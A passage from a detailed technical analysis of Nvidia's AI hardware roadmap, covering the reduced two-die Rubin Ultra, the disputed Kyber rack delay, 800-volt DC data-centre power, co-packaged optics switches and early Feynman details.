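| Two-die Rubin Ultra in Oberon | 72 | 144 | 3.6 |
| Two-die Rubin Ultra in Kyber | 144 | 288 | 7.2 |
| Four-die Rubin Ultra in Oberon | 72 | 288 | 7.2 |
| Four-die Rubin Ultra in Kyber | 144 | 576 | 14.4 |

A two-die Rubin Ultra would therefore have about the same computing power as the Rubin GPU already on sale. Shilov expects Nvidia to find some extra performance to justify the upgrade, but says the smaller package would be less competitive with AMD's MI500 series. Wccftech lists the MI500 series with four dies and expects it around the second half of 2027.

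A smaller Rubin Ultra might lose little or no memory bandwidth. Nvidia's 2025 plan gave the Kyber rack 4.6 petabytes a second, or 32 terabytes a second per package, which is only 2 terabytes a second for each of the package's 16 stacks. Eight of the faster HBM4E stacks that suppliers are now sampling could provide 29 to 32 terabytes a second, which would be up to 67% faster than Rubin. That would help decode much more than training, but only if Nvidia chooses HBM4E over the ordinary HBM4 it has also tested.

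The two dies would also share 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth. If four dies had shared it, each would have had half as much as a Rubin die had at launch, so the four-die package might have been much less than twice as fast for work that depends on communication between GPUs.

Wccftech reports that some analysts argue Nvidia is moving the assembly from the package to the circuit board rather than reducing the product. Two two-die packages on a board have as much silicon as one four-die package, but connections across a board are slower than those inside a package. To match the original rack, Nvidia would also need to fit 288 packages into Kyber instead of 144. If it can't, customers will need more racks for the same computing power. As Shilov points out, each GPU should cost less than the four-die version, but a customer who has to buy more racks may still spend more.

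Some later estimates still seem to describe the larger package. In August, 中华网's *英伟达Kyber机柜显露真容 内存总量飙升至340.4TB 造价或高达4160万美元* (2026) cited Bank of America and UBS reports that put the cost of a Kyber rack at up to $41.6 million. The rack would have 124.4 terabytes of HBM4E, or 864 gigabytes per GPU. That is more than the 512 gigabytes that eight stacks could hold at most under the HBM4 standard, so the estimate is a poor guide to the price of a rack with two-die GPUs.

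### The dispute over Kyber's date

On July 5, 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote on X that Kyber NVL144 had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028, because of problems manufacturing the midplane. It also said Nvidia had dropped a stopgap called NVL72x2, which would have joined two Oberon racks back to back over copper. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's largest customers had balked at running two linked cabinets as a single unit. One likely reason is that a fault or repair in either cabinet could interrupt work on all 144 GPUs.

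SemiAnalysis expected NVL576, which links eight Oberon racks optically, to be delayed as well or to ship in small numbers until the optics mature. In its view, this left Nvidia with "no proven solution" for connecting more than 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs over NVLink in 2027.

Nvidia rejected the report the next day. It gave Tom's Hardware a short statement and responded to CNBC's coverage by saying that its product roadmap was unchanged, according to TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026). The company had shown a Kyber rack and a midplane less than four months earlier, and it knows far more about its own production than an outside firm does. But when Nvidia described the rack in detail in March, it said only that Kyber would first appear with Rubin Ultra and gave no date, so a general statement about the roadmap doesn't show when customers will get the rack.

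Share prices of suppliers in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong fell sharply after the report. The Decoder wrote that analysts saw this mostly as profit-taking rather than a sign of weaker AI spending. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites supply-chain sources in Taiwan who said a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap, its market dominance or global server supply chains.

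Even if SemiAnalysis is right about the delay, these suppliers could be right about its effect. Many of them can sell parts for Oberon racks if Kyber is late, so a postponement would change what they make more than how much they sell. But they also have a commercial reason to reassure investors.

SemiAnalysis had disputed the date of the Kyber rack, not the GPU. The assurance in NVIDIA's November results and the 2027 date for Rubin Ultra that Kerravala reported from the earnings call therefore don't settle the matter either.

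Wccftech expects Nvidia to solve the problems soon, arguing that Blackwell also needed chip and rack changes but still reached volume production on time. Nvidia did eventually fix the reliability problems with Blackwell's copper backplane, but it could ship those racks while it improved the cartridges. It can't ship Kyber until a manufacturer can make enough working midplanes.

The evidence that Rubin Ultra will have two dies is stronger than the evidence that its Kyber rack will be delayed. SemiAnalysis, the Commercial Times and the memory sizes of the August samples all support the two-die package. Only SemiAnalysis gives the 2028 date for the rack, although the midplane is difficult enough to make a long delay believable.

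### What customers could buy in 2027

In March 2026, Nvidia planned to offer three sizes of Rubin Ultra system. The middle column below shows what would be available if Nvidia has dropped the four-die package but can still deliver Kyber on time.

| | March 2026 plan | Two dies, Kyber on time | SemiAnalysis's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra NVL72 (Oberon) | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 (Kyber) | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
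| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2027 | 2027 | Small numbers in 2027, or later |
| GPU dies per package | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest rating for one rack in 2027 (exaflops) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

The NVL576 entries for 2027 are the least certain. Even in March, before they reported any delay, Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to build that system only in low volume for testing. Nvidia had a working prototype called Polyphe, but it used Blackwell GPUs.

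By every account, Rubin Ultra will be available in Oberon racks in 2027, so that is the safest version for customers to plan around. If SemiAnalysis is right, a customer who expected one four-die Kyber rack would need four Oberon racks for the same arithmetic throughput. Each rack would be a separate NVLink group, and a much slower network would connect them. The customer could also buy Vera Rubin racks with the same arithmetic rating without waiting. A customer who mainly trains models might have little reason to wait for Rubin Ultra, but one who mainly serves long conversations could benefit from its faster memory.

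Customers designing buildings around Kyber face a harder choice. The 600-kilowatt figure dates from the four-die plan, and Lockwood notes that Nvidia didn't restate the power requirement when it showed the new rack in 2026. If power use falls in line with the number of dies, a two-die Kyber rack would need closer to 300 kilowatts. Customers who build for 600 may pay for electrical equipment and cooling that the rack never uses, but building for 300 may leave too little capacity for later GPUs.

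If Kyber is delayed to 2028, it would also arrive in the year Nvidia plans to launch Feynman, which is meant to use the same rack. Some customers might then skip the Kyber version of Rubin Ultra. If the midplane were still hard to make by then, it could delay Feynman too.

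## Why do future racks need 800-volt direct current?

Nvidia designed Kyber to run on 800 volts of direct current (DC) because carrying power the way today's racks do would leave little room for GPUs in such a dense rack. NVLink's copper connections work only over short distances, so engineers have to pack more GPUs, and more power, into the same space. Today's racks take in alternating current (AC), which keeps reversing direction, and convert it to DC at about 54 volts.

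### From the grid to the chip

Electricity usually reaches a large data center as AC at tens of thousands of volts. A transformer lowers it to 415 or 480 volts. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) then converts it to DC, which its batteries need, and back to AC. Power supplies in each rack turn it into 54-volt DC, and thick copper busbars carry it to the trays. Converters on the circuit boards lower it in steps to less than 1 volt at the die.

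NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes a shorter path, with an interim version for existing buildings:

| | Today | Interim version | Full 800-volt design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the building | About 35,000 volts AC to 415 or 480 | Same as today | About 35,000 volts AC to 800 volts DC |
| Backup power | UPS converts AC to DC and back | UPS, or batteries beside the racks | Batteries connected to the DC supply |
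| At the rack | AC to 54 volts DC | AC to 800 volts DC in a separate cabinet, then to 54 in the rack | 800 volts DC goes straight to the trays |
| On the board | 54 volts to less than 1 | Same as today | 800 volts to 12 or 50, then to less than 1 |

The full design removes the separate step down to 415 or 480 volts, both UPS conversions and the rack's AC-to-DC power supplies.

It is less clear how Kyber will handle the last voltage reductions. In October 2025, Nvidia described a converter that lowers 800 volts to about 12 right next to the GPU and takes up 26% less area than a multi-stage one. Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang (2026), in *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*, expected Kyber to step down to 50 volts first. The chipmaker Navitas has since shown a 12-volt board that it developed with Nvidia, according to Semiconductor Today's *Navitas collaborates with NVIDIA on 24kW, 800V-to-12V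 power delivery board*. At its full 24 kilowatts, the board takes in 30 amps and puts out 2,000, so it has to sit close to the chips.

### Why higher voltage needs less copper

Current is power divided by voltage. For a 600-kilowatt rack:

600,000 watts ÷ 54 volts ≈ 11,100 amps

600,000 watts ÷ 800 volts = 750 amps

The heat lost in a conductor is the square of the current times the resistance. The current is 14.8 times lower at 800 volts than at 54 volts, so the loss in the same conductor is about 220 times lower. In practice, engineers would use a thinner conductor. One with a fifteenth of the copper would have 15 times the resistance, but it would still lose only about a fifteenth as much power as the original did at 54 volts.

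Inside the rack, the space and weight of the equipment are a bigger problem than this loss. A busbar with a resistance of 10 millionths of an ohm would lose 1.2 kilowatts as heat at 54 volts, only 0.2% of the rack's power. But NVIDIA calculates that a one-megawatt rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar, and that its power supplies would take up 64 rack units, more than a whole standard rack. The busbars for a gigawatt of such racks would weigh up to 200 metric tons. NVIDIA's post originally gave this figure as half a million tons, which was more than 2,000 times too high.

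Between the UPS and the rack, the benefit is smaller because the voltage there is already 415 or 480 volts. Nvidia said in May 2025 that the same size of conductor could carry 85% more power at 800 volts DC than at 415 volts AC. Five months later it said 157%. The 85% figure matches a comparison of power per wire, with five wires for AC and three for DC. The 157% figure matches the ratio of the voltages multiplied by 4/3, for four AC wires and three DC wires. That calculation leaves out the extra power that three-phase AC carries, so the 85% figure is safer.

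### How much electricity it could save

In May 2025, Nvidia projected that 800-volt DC would improve efficiency from the grid to the chip by up to 5% and cut maintenance costs by up to 70% and total cost of ownership by up to 30%. It published no measurements to support these figures.

Bontigui and colleagues estimated the efficiency of each stage and multiplied the results:

| Design | Share of power that reaches the chips |
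|---|---|
| Today's AC design | 82.0% |
| 800-volt cabinet beside the racks, central UPS kept | 83.7% |
| 800 volts to the trays, no central UPS | 86.5% |
| One large AC-to-DC converter for the data hall | 86.9% |
| Direct conversion from medium voltage | 87.4% |

The total gain is close to Nvidia's 5%, but about half of it comes in the step that removes the central UPS. Google and Meta did that years ago in AC data centers by putting batteries in the racks, so they should save less by switching to 800 volts.

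By these estimates, the first step would save only about 23 kilowatts for each megawatt of computing equipment, worth $16,000 a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Bontigui and colleagues put the added cost of equipment at $400,000 to $500,000 per megawatt, so the electricity savings alone would take at least 25 years to cover it. An operator who can't get more power from the grid might still want the equipment, because 23 kilowatts could run about nine more Rubin GPUs.

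### The new equipment

Most operators will start with what Nvidia calls a power rack, a cabinet that stands beside the compute racks and turns the building's AC into 800-volt DC. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, puts the power rack's capacity at about 660 kilowatts, and one can supply two Vera Rubin racks. Each compute rack needs a converter to lower the 800 volts to 54, but its trays stay the same.

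The next step is a "power center" at the end of each row, which would supply up to 2 megawatts through an overhead busway. Nvidia expects the first in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest. For new buildings, it plans 4.8-megawatt blocks that each supply a whole data hall, probably from containers outside. The first blocks could combine an ordinary transformer with a rectifier, which converts AC to DC.

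Nvidia eventually wants to replace that pair with a solid-state transformer. An ordinary transformer passes energy through an iron core in 50 or 60 cycles a second. A solid-state transformer uses electronic switches to raise that to 20,000 or more, so each cycle carries much less energy and the core can be about 90% smaller. A solid-state transformer can also adjust its output as the load changes.

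The switches that handle the highest voltages use silicon carbide, which withstands more voltage than ordinary silicon and wastes less energy when it switches quickly. Gallium nitride switches even faster but handles less voltage, so it suits the converters near the GPU.

Solid-state transformers are still too small for Nvidia's plans. A prototype from ETH Zurich reached 98% efficiency at 400 kilowatts, one-twelfth the capacity of an Nvidia block. Most commercial models take in about 15,000 volts, while many large AI sites distribute power at 34,500. Nvidia expects the next generation of these transformers around 2029. ETH researchers also found that an ordinary transformer with a silicon-carbide rectifier can be just as efficient, so an 800-volt site doesn't have to wait for solid-state ones.

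### Smoothing the power of synchronized training

During training, a rack's power use can swing from about 30% to 100% of its maximum and back within milliseconds. Across a large site, these synchronized swings can add up to hundreds of megawatts and disturb the grid.

Nvidia wants to use capacitors near the racks for the fastest changes in power demand and large batteries for slower ones. Each shelf of its power rack supplies 110 kilowatts and has six power supplies, each with capacitors that store 1,200 joules. Suppose a shelf's load alternates between 110 and 33 kilowatts, spending equal time at each. To keep the draw from the grid at the average of 71.5 kilowatts, the capacitors must supply 38.5 kilowatts during each peak. Their combined 7,200 joules would last at most 0.19 seconds. A shelf can also have batteries that supply 80 kilowatts for a minute. Lockwood thinks the batteries are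 mainly meant to protect the building's electrical equipment from these swings, rather than to keep the GPUs running in a power cut.

Batteries and capacitors are DC devices, so operators can connect them to an 800-volt DC supply without first converting their output to AC. But smoothing doesn't require 800 volts, since Vera Rubin racks that run on AC already have smoothing capacitors.

### Arc faults and electrical codes

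If someone unplugs a cable while it carries a large current, the current can jump the gap as an arc, a stream of extremely hot plasma. AC falls to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps the arc go out, but DC never does, so an arc can keep burning.

Nvidia's connector prevents this with a lock. When a technician releases it, a switch upstream cuts the power before the plug can come out. For short circuits, Nvidia plans to start with mechanical breakers, which are widely available but can take about 20 milliseconds to stop the current. Solid-state breakers stop it in less than a millisecond, before it peaks, but they cost more and many still need certification.

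Engineers also disagree about how to ground the system. If they connect it to earth through a large resistance, a single fault causes only a small current, and the racks can keep running while staff find the problem. A direct connection is simpler and makes faults easier to detect, but a fault causes a much larger current. Equipment makers are designing for different grounding methods, which could make their products harder to combine.

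US electrical codes don't fully cover 800-volt data centers yet. The industry hopes for full support in the 2029 edition of the National Electrical Code, but Bontigui and colleagues expect only partial rules by then and complete ones in 2032 or 2035. Until then, operators may need local approval for each site, which is easier for a cloud company with its own code specialists than for a small operator. The power rack is simpler to approve because existing standards for computer equipment apply to it.

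### Retrofitting and cooling

With a power rack, an operator doesn't have to rebuild the electrical rooms, but the rack takes up floor space, needs 12 to 24 heavy AC cables, and requires a large enough AC supply to the row. Chillers, pumps and lights will still run mostly on AC, so even a new 800-volt building needs both AC and DC wiring.

Raising the voltage doesn't reduce the heat from the chips. To remove 600 kilowatts with water that warms by 10°C, a cooling system has to pump more than 14 liters through the rack every second. The power equipment needs cooling too. At the 97.5% efficiency that Bontigui and colleagues assume, a fully loaded power rack would give off about 17 kilowatts of heat. The first model uses air cooling, and Nvidia plans to cool the next one only with liquid.

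### The plus-or-minus 400-volt alternative

Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote a competing specification called Diablo 400, published in draft in May 2025. Its standard version has three power wires, one at +400 volts, one at −400 and one at 0. The +400 and −400 wires are 800 volts apart, so the current is the same as in Nvidia's two-wire design, but neither is normally more than 400 volts from ground.

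This lets manufacturers use parts made for 400-volt electric cars. Google's engineers said they wanted to "leverage the supply chain established by electric vehicles". But the third wire adds copper and complicates the connectors.

The companies are no longer clearly split between the two systems. Diablo 400 also allows a two-wire 800-volt version. Google and Microsoft published a white paper on 800-volt DC with Nvidia in March 2026 and a specification for solid-state transformers in July, according to NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*. Suppliers are preparing for both systems. Vertiv introduced a power rack in May that can supply either, ServerNews' *Vertiv дополнила серию решений для электропитания 800 В DC* (2026) reports.

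### Can 800-volt sites go ahead without Kyber?

Nvidia planned to start producing its 800-volt power rack in the third quarter of 2026, as an option for Vera Rubin. Few customers need it yet. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) estimates that a Vera Rubin rack draws about 225 kilowatts, which ordinary power supplies can handle, and does not expect 800 volts to be widely used until 2028.

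SemiAnalysis was more pessimistic in June. According to GMT8 Press' *The landing time of 800VDC and CPO will be delayed* (2026), the firm reported that large cloud companies were questioning 800-volt DC and that volume shipments had slipped past 2028, while the 400-volt version was still on schedule for the second half of 2026. Two weeks earlier, Bontigui and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, had forecast that 800-volt equipment would supply 39 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030.

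The Chinese company Envision says it completed the first commercial data center deployment of an integrated 800-volt system, in Inner Mongolia, after testing that began in August (Tom's Hardware's *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system*). The campus's first phase is 120 megawatts, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)*. The deployment is evidence that 800-volt distribution can work at a commercial site, but it doesn't show that Nvidia's equipment is ready, because Envision built the site around its own power system.

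Operators don't have to wait for Kyber, because Nvidia's 800-to-54-volt converter works in today's NVL72 racks. Huntington and Tu also show that Nvidia can take 54-volt racks much further:

| Nvidia's rack power designs | Maximum power | Voltage inside the rack |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 145 kilowatts | 54 |
| Second generation (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 330 kilowatts | 54 |
| Third generation, fully liquid-cooled | 570 kilowatts | 54 |
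| Fourth generation | Approaching 1 megawatt | 800 |

TrendForce expects a Rubin Ultra rack to draw 660 kilowatts, which would exceed the third-generation limit. But it published that estimate days before SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had dropped the four-die package. If a two-die Kyber needs closer to 300 kilowatts, a 54-volt system could in principle supply it. Kyber customers would still need an 800-volt supply, because Nvidia designed the blades to take it directly. But if Kyber doesn't arrive until 2028, operators have less reason to pay for 800-volt equipment in 2027.

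## Why is Nvidia putting optics inside its network switches?

A network for 100,000 Rubin GPUs can use more than 15 megawatts just to convert signals between electricity and light. Pluggable transceivers, small modules that slot into the front of a switch, currently do this conversion. Nvidia has started to replace them with co-packaged optics, which convert the signals beside the switch chip. This saves power and removes hundreds of thousands of parts that can fail and stall a training run.

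### Why pluggable transceivers use so much power

Each lane, or data channel, in Nvidia's newest switches carries 200 gigabits a second. Copper can carry a signal that fast only a short distance, so longer links use optical fiber. In an ordinary data center, the first switch is in the same rack as the servers, close enough for copper cables. According to Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, operators of AI data centers have moved that switch to the end of the row, so even the first link needs optics.

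With pluggable transceivers, an electrical signal has to cross the switch's circuit board and a connector before it becomes light. It can lose 22 decibels, which leaves 0.6% of its power. A digital signal processor in the transceiver then has to clean up the signal. Nvidia says each interface often draws 30 watts as a result. Its current figure for Ethernet is 25 watts per port.

The number of transceivers depends on how many layers of switches the network has. *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, a post by Lambda, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, gives about 655,000 transceivers for a network of 128,000 GPUs, or about five per GPU. This matches a network with three layers, where each GPU needs one link to the first layer, one from the first to the second and one from the second to the third. These three links have six ends, of which five are at switches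 and one is at the GPU's network adapter.

A Rubin GPU has two 800-gigabit links, which together fill one port of 1.6 terabits a second. For 100,000 GPUs, the transceivers in the switches would therefore need:

100,000 GPUs × 5 ports × 25 to 30 watts = 12.5 to 15 megawatts

The adapters' transceivers raise the total to between 15 and 18 megawatts. At Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU for a whole data center, that is 6% to 7% of the site's power. Gilad Shainer, who runs Nvidia's networking business, put the figure at 40 megawatts for 100,000 servers (Shainer (2025), in *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories*). Each server contains several GPUs, and if it has four, that is 10 megawatts per 100,000 GPUs.

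### How co-packaged optics work

The light comes from lasers in removable modules at the front of the switch. They shine constantly and carry no data themselves. In a pluggable transceiver every lane has its own laser, but here one laser feeds four, so a 1.6-terabit port needs two lasers instead of eight.

Fibers take the light to an optical engine, a stack of two chips beside the switch chip. One chip guides the light through tiny silicon channels, and the other contains the electronics. Each channel runs past a micro-ring modulator, a silicon ring much narrower than a human hair. Light builds up in the ring only if a whole number of wavelengths fits around it. A small voltage changes the speed of light in the ring, which changes the wavelengths that fit. The electronics vary this voltage to dim or brighten the light in the channel, and the changes in brightness carry the data. At the far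 end of the link, a detector turns the light back into an electrical signal.

Micro-rings use little power, but heat changes which wavelengths resonate in them, so the optical engine has to keep each ring at a steady temperature even though it sits next to a very hot chip. Nvidia cools both the chip and the engines with liquid.

The fibers plug into the top of each engine through a detachable connector. The manufacturer attaches them last, so it can test the engines and solder them down with standard machines without the fibers in the way. Testing the engines first matters because each Spectrum-X package holds 36 of them, according to NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain*. If 1% of untested engines were faulty, about 30% of packages would have at least one bad engine. NVIDIA says testing achieves a "guaranteed 100% yield", but that can apply only to the engines it selects, because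 soldering and fiber attachment can still go wrong.

With the engine so close, the electrical signal loses only about 4 decibels, and 40% of its power arrives. That is an improvement of 18 decibels, which means about 63 times as much power arrives (10^(18/10)). Nvidia calls this 63 times better signal integrity, though it doesn't mean 63 times fewer errors.

A signal this strong doesn't need the extra processor, so power falls to 9 watts per interface by Nvidia's older figures, or 5 watts per port by its newer ones. In a system with 100,000 Rubin GPUs, the switches would use about 10 megawatts less, enough to run another 4,000 GPUs.

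Lambda calculates a similar saving of 4.4 megawatts for 41,472 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, or 10.6 megawatts per 100,000 GPUs. But it assumes only one 800-gigabit link per GPU, so its saving per gigabit is twice as large. This may be because it compares the power of whole switches, 3.95 kilowatts against 7, which may include differences in cooling.

### The InfiniBand and Ethernet switches

Nvidia sells the technology as Quantum-X Photonics for InfiniBand and Spectrum-X Photonics for Ethernet.

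| Switch | Network | 800-gigabit ports | Total capacity (terabits a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-X Q3450 | InfiniBand | 144 | 115.2 |
| Spectrum-X SN6810 | Ethernet, one Spectrum-6 chip | 128 | 102.4 |
| Spectrum-X SN6800 | Ethernet, four Spectrum-6 chips | 512 | 409.6 |

The number of ports on each switch determines how many GPUs a network can connect with two layers of switches. Each lower switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for links to the upper layer. With 144-port switches, the limit is 144 × 72, or 10,368 GPUs.

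The SN6800 can also run as 2,048 ports of 200 gigabits. Fibers inside the chassis can spread the four lanes of each 800-gigabit port across the four chips, so each chip acts as a 512-port switch. Two layers of these switches can then connect 512 × 256, or 131,072, GPUs, with each GPU joining several of these slower networks in parallel. A cluster of that size would not need a third layer, and the number of switch ports per GPU would fall from five to three. Using fewer ports would save power in addition to what co-packaged optics saves.

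### When the switches arrived

In March 2025, NVIDIA said it expected the InfiniBand switches later that year and the Ethernet switches in 2026. It has since moved the InfiniBand date to early 2026.

After testing engineering samples, Lambda announced on November 16, 2026, that Nvidia's photonic switches were connecting more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at its Quebec campus. The companies called it the first large-scale deployment of the technology for production work (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). The switches have 144 ports, so they are the InfiniBand version. Nvidia may have delivered smaller numbers earlier, but customers didn't see the switches working at scale until most of a year after the original date.

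The Ethernet switches have kept closer to schedule. They were in full production by August 2026, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers*, and TrendForce says Nvidia has begun shipping them to selected partners. Nvidia names CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as first adopters, and StorageReview adds IBM Cloud and Nebius. But adoption can mean anything from a trial to a full data center. If Lambda's InfiniBand cluster was the first large deployment, none of these companies had a large Ethernet deployment running before mid-November.

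### Are they more reliable?

In 2025, Nvidia claimed 3.5 times the power efficiency of pluggable optics and 10 times the resiliency. It now claims 5 times the efficiency and 15 times the reliability.

Lambda's tests support more modest claims. Compared with pluggable optics, throughput was the same, and latency was 3.8% lower at rack scale and 10.1% lower across a larger group of racks. The optics ran at a median of 36°C instead of 51°C. EconoTimes' *Lambda cuts network delays in AI cluster tests, Nvidia says* (2026) notes that Nvidia published the results without test dates, durations or absolute latencies. The tests don't address the reliability claim, which would require failure data collected over a long period.

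Meta has the longest record of using co-packaged optics, but in switches made by Nvidia's rival Broadcom. Their lanes run at 100 gigabits a second, compared with 200 for Nvidia's. Broadcom (2025) announced in October that its switches had run at Meta for a million port-hours without a link flap, a brief loss of connection. It also reported that co-packaging had cut the power used by optics by 65%, which is less than the 80% Nvidia now claims.

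Three weeks later, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, Drew Alduino, described a larger test with 15 million device-hours. The co-packaged parts went about five times as long between failures as pluggable ones, according to Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025). By March 2026, Meta had accumulated more than 50 million hours of testing. Alduino said the early data still favored co-packaged optics, but that Meta needed longer-term results to be confident about failure rates (Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026)).

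These totals are small compared with what a real cluster accumulates. A network with 500,000 ports reaches a million port-hours in two hours and 50 million in about four days. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* gives an average of 2.5 million hours between failures for Broadcom's parts. At that rate, the network would have a failure every five hours. If pluggable transceivers fail five times as often, a network using them would have a failure every hour.

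The fivefold ratio is rough because Meta had only 2 million hours of data on pluggable optics in October 2025. At one failure per 500,000 hours, that would be about four failures. It is still reasonable to expect Nvidia's switches to be more reliable than pluggable optics, since they follow the same principle of using fewer parts, but nobody outside Nvidia has shown that they are 15 times as reliable.

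### Repairs and suppliers

A technician can replace a pluggable transceiver in seconds, but if an optical engine fails, the operator may have to remove the whole switch. Alduino uses the term "blast radius" for the amount of equipment that one fault takes out of service.

Suppose a pluggable network has five failures, and each disconnects one port for an hour. Over the same period, a co-packaged network has only one failure, but replacing the 144-port switch disconnects every port for four hours. The pluggable network loses 5 port-hours and the co-packaged one loses 576. An operator could avoid most of this loss by routing data around the faulty port and leaving the repair until scheduled maintenance, but this would require spare capacity, which would reduce the savings.

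Nvidia has made some repairs easier. It keeps the lasers in 18 modules, each serving eight ports, that technicians can replace on site. Four of the 36 engines in a Spectrum-X package are spares, according to NAND Research. Alduino also said in 2025 that Meta had seen no failures it couldn't repair in its first 15 million hours.

Customers can buy pluggable transceivers from several competing companies, so they also lose bargaining power when the optics come built into the switch. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) says pluggables remained the default because they were relatively cheap, familiar and built to common standards. *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* (2026) argues that standard packaging will matter more for adoption than peak performance. But Nvidia has shown its InfiniBand switch connected to racks that still use pluggable modules, so customers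 can still choose who supplies the optics at the GPU end.

Nvidia itself depends on a few suppliers. TSMC makes the photonic chips, SPIL packages and tests them, Lumentum makes the laser chips, TFC Communication builds the laser modules, and Foxconn assembles the switches. A three-layer network of 100,000 Rubin GPUs would need about a million lasers for its switches instead of 4 million, but each has to be powerful enough for four lanes, so an ordinary transceiver laser won't necessarily do. TrendForce is more concerned about engine yields, photonic chip capacity and advanced packaging as possible limits than about lasers, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*.

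### The simpler alternative

Linear pluggable optics offer some of the same savings in a module that technicians can still swap. They leave out the transceiver's signal processor and rely on circuits in the switch chip and network adapter to correct the signal. Dell says this reduces the number of signal processors per link from four to two, and lists lower power, cost and latency among the benefits.

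However, the electrical signal still has to cross the circuit board, so the chips at each end must compensate for most of the loss that co-packaging avoids. This gets harder as lanes get faster. ServeTheHome expects co-packaged optics to become almost mandatory at around 448 gigabits per lane, roughly the next generation. At today's 200 gigabits per lane, operators who worry about repairs can reasonably stay with pluggable modules and pay for the extra electricity.

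### Optical links for NVLink

NVLink still uses copper inside the rack, and replacing it is harder because it carries much more data. Nvidia launched NVLink 6 at 14.4 terabits a second per GPU in each direction and lowered that to 12 in October 2026, which is 7.5 times as much as a Rubin GPU can send over the network between racks. With pluggable transceivers that use 25 watts per 1.6 terabits a second, each GPU would need the equivalent of 7.5 transceivers at its own end and 7.5 at the switches, which would use 375 watts in total. The optics for a rack of 72 GPUs would use 27 kilowatts. Co-packaged optical engines that use 5 watts for the same bandwidth would reduce this to 5.4 kilowatts, but copper avoids converting between electrical and optical signals altogether.

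Copper cables also have no lasers or modulators to fail. Alduino asked in 2025 how anyone would find something "more scalable and more reliable than a copper wire". Faults matter more within an NVLink group than between racks, because the group's GPUs work so closely together that one bad link can interrupt many of them. An optical engine inside the GPU's package would be an even bigger risk, since a failure could mean replacing the GPU and its memory too. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) says such engines should fail much less often than the electronics around them. It discusses using hundreds of slower channels, with some spares, so that a link keeps working when a few light sources fail.

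Copper can't reach much farther than a rack. Alduino said that going beyond 144 processors pushes against copper's practical limits, and that groups of more than 256 would probably need optics.

Nvidia plans to combine copper and optical links in the Rubin Ultra NVL576, which uses copper inside each rack and optics between racks, and in Feynman's Kyber racks. It can then put the optical engines beside the switches and leave the GPUs on copper. Nvidia is using the same optical hardware for its InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink switches to keep manufacturing costs down, according to Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026). Solutions to problems in clusters like Lambda's should therefore also help with NVLink.

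The NVL72 and Kyber NVL144 versions of Rubin Ultra don't need optical NVLink. If immature optics delay the NVL576, as SemiAnalysis expects, customers can still buy the two smaller versions, but they won't be able to connect more than 72 or 144 GPUs over NVLink.

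## What is known about Feynman?

Feynman is the architecture Nvidia plans to release after Rubin, in 2028. Nvidia has named its main parts but has said little about how they will work.

A roadmap slide in Nvidia's keynote deck listed Feynman with "Next-Gen HBM" (NVIDIA, 2025). Mujtaba (2026) recalls in *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* that Nvidia planned at that point to pair it with Vera, the CPU used with Rubin. In March 2026 Nvidia changed the memory to custom HBM, added die stacking and replaced Vera with Rosa. Huang didn't mention stacking or memory when he described Feynman in the NVIDIA transcript, so those details probably come from his slides.

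Nvidia has added little since. It described Rosa's cores in July and repeated the 2028 date in November. *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破* (杨, 2026) doesn't include Feynman in its summary of the main announcements from Nvidia's Washington conference on December 1.

| | Stated by Nvidia | Reported by outlets or analysts | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | New architecture, stacked dies | TSMC's A16 process | More than 2,000 watts |
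| Memory | Custom HBM | Hybrid-bonded HBM from Samsung in 2029 | A version of HBM4E; over a terabyte per package |
| CPU | Rosa, with faster cores than Vera | | Shorter CPU design cycle |
| Decode chip | LP40 | Connects over NVLink | |
| Packaging | | Intel's EMIB | |
| Rack | Kyber, with copper and optical NVLink | Up to 1,152 GPUs joined over NVLink | |

### Stacking GPU dies

Rubin's two dies lie side by side, so a signal between them may have to travel several centimeters. Stacking them could reduce that distance to less than a tenth of a millimeter, and shorter connections need less energy. Suppose two dies exchange 10 terabytes a second, and each bit takes 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to send sideways or 0.1 to send through a stack. The connection would use 160 watts with the dies side by side and 8 watts with them stacked.

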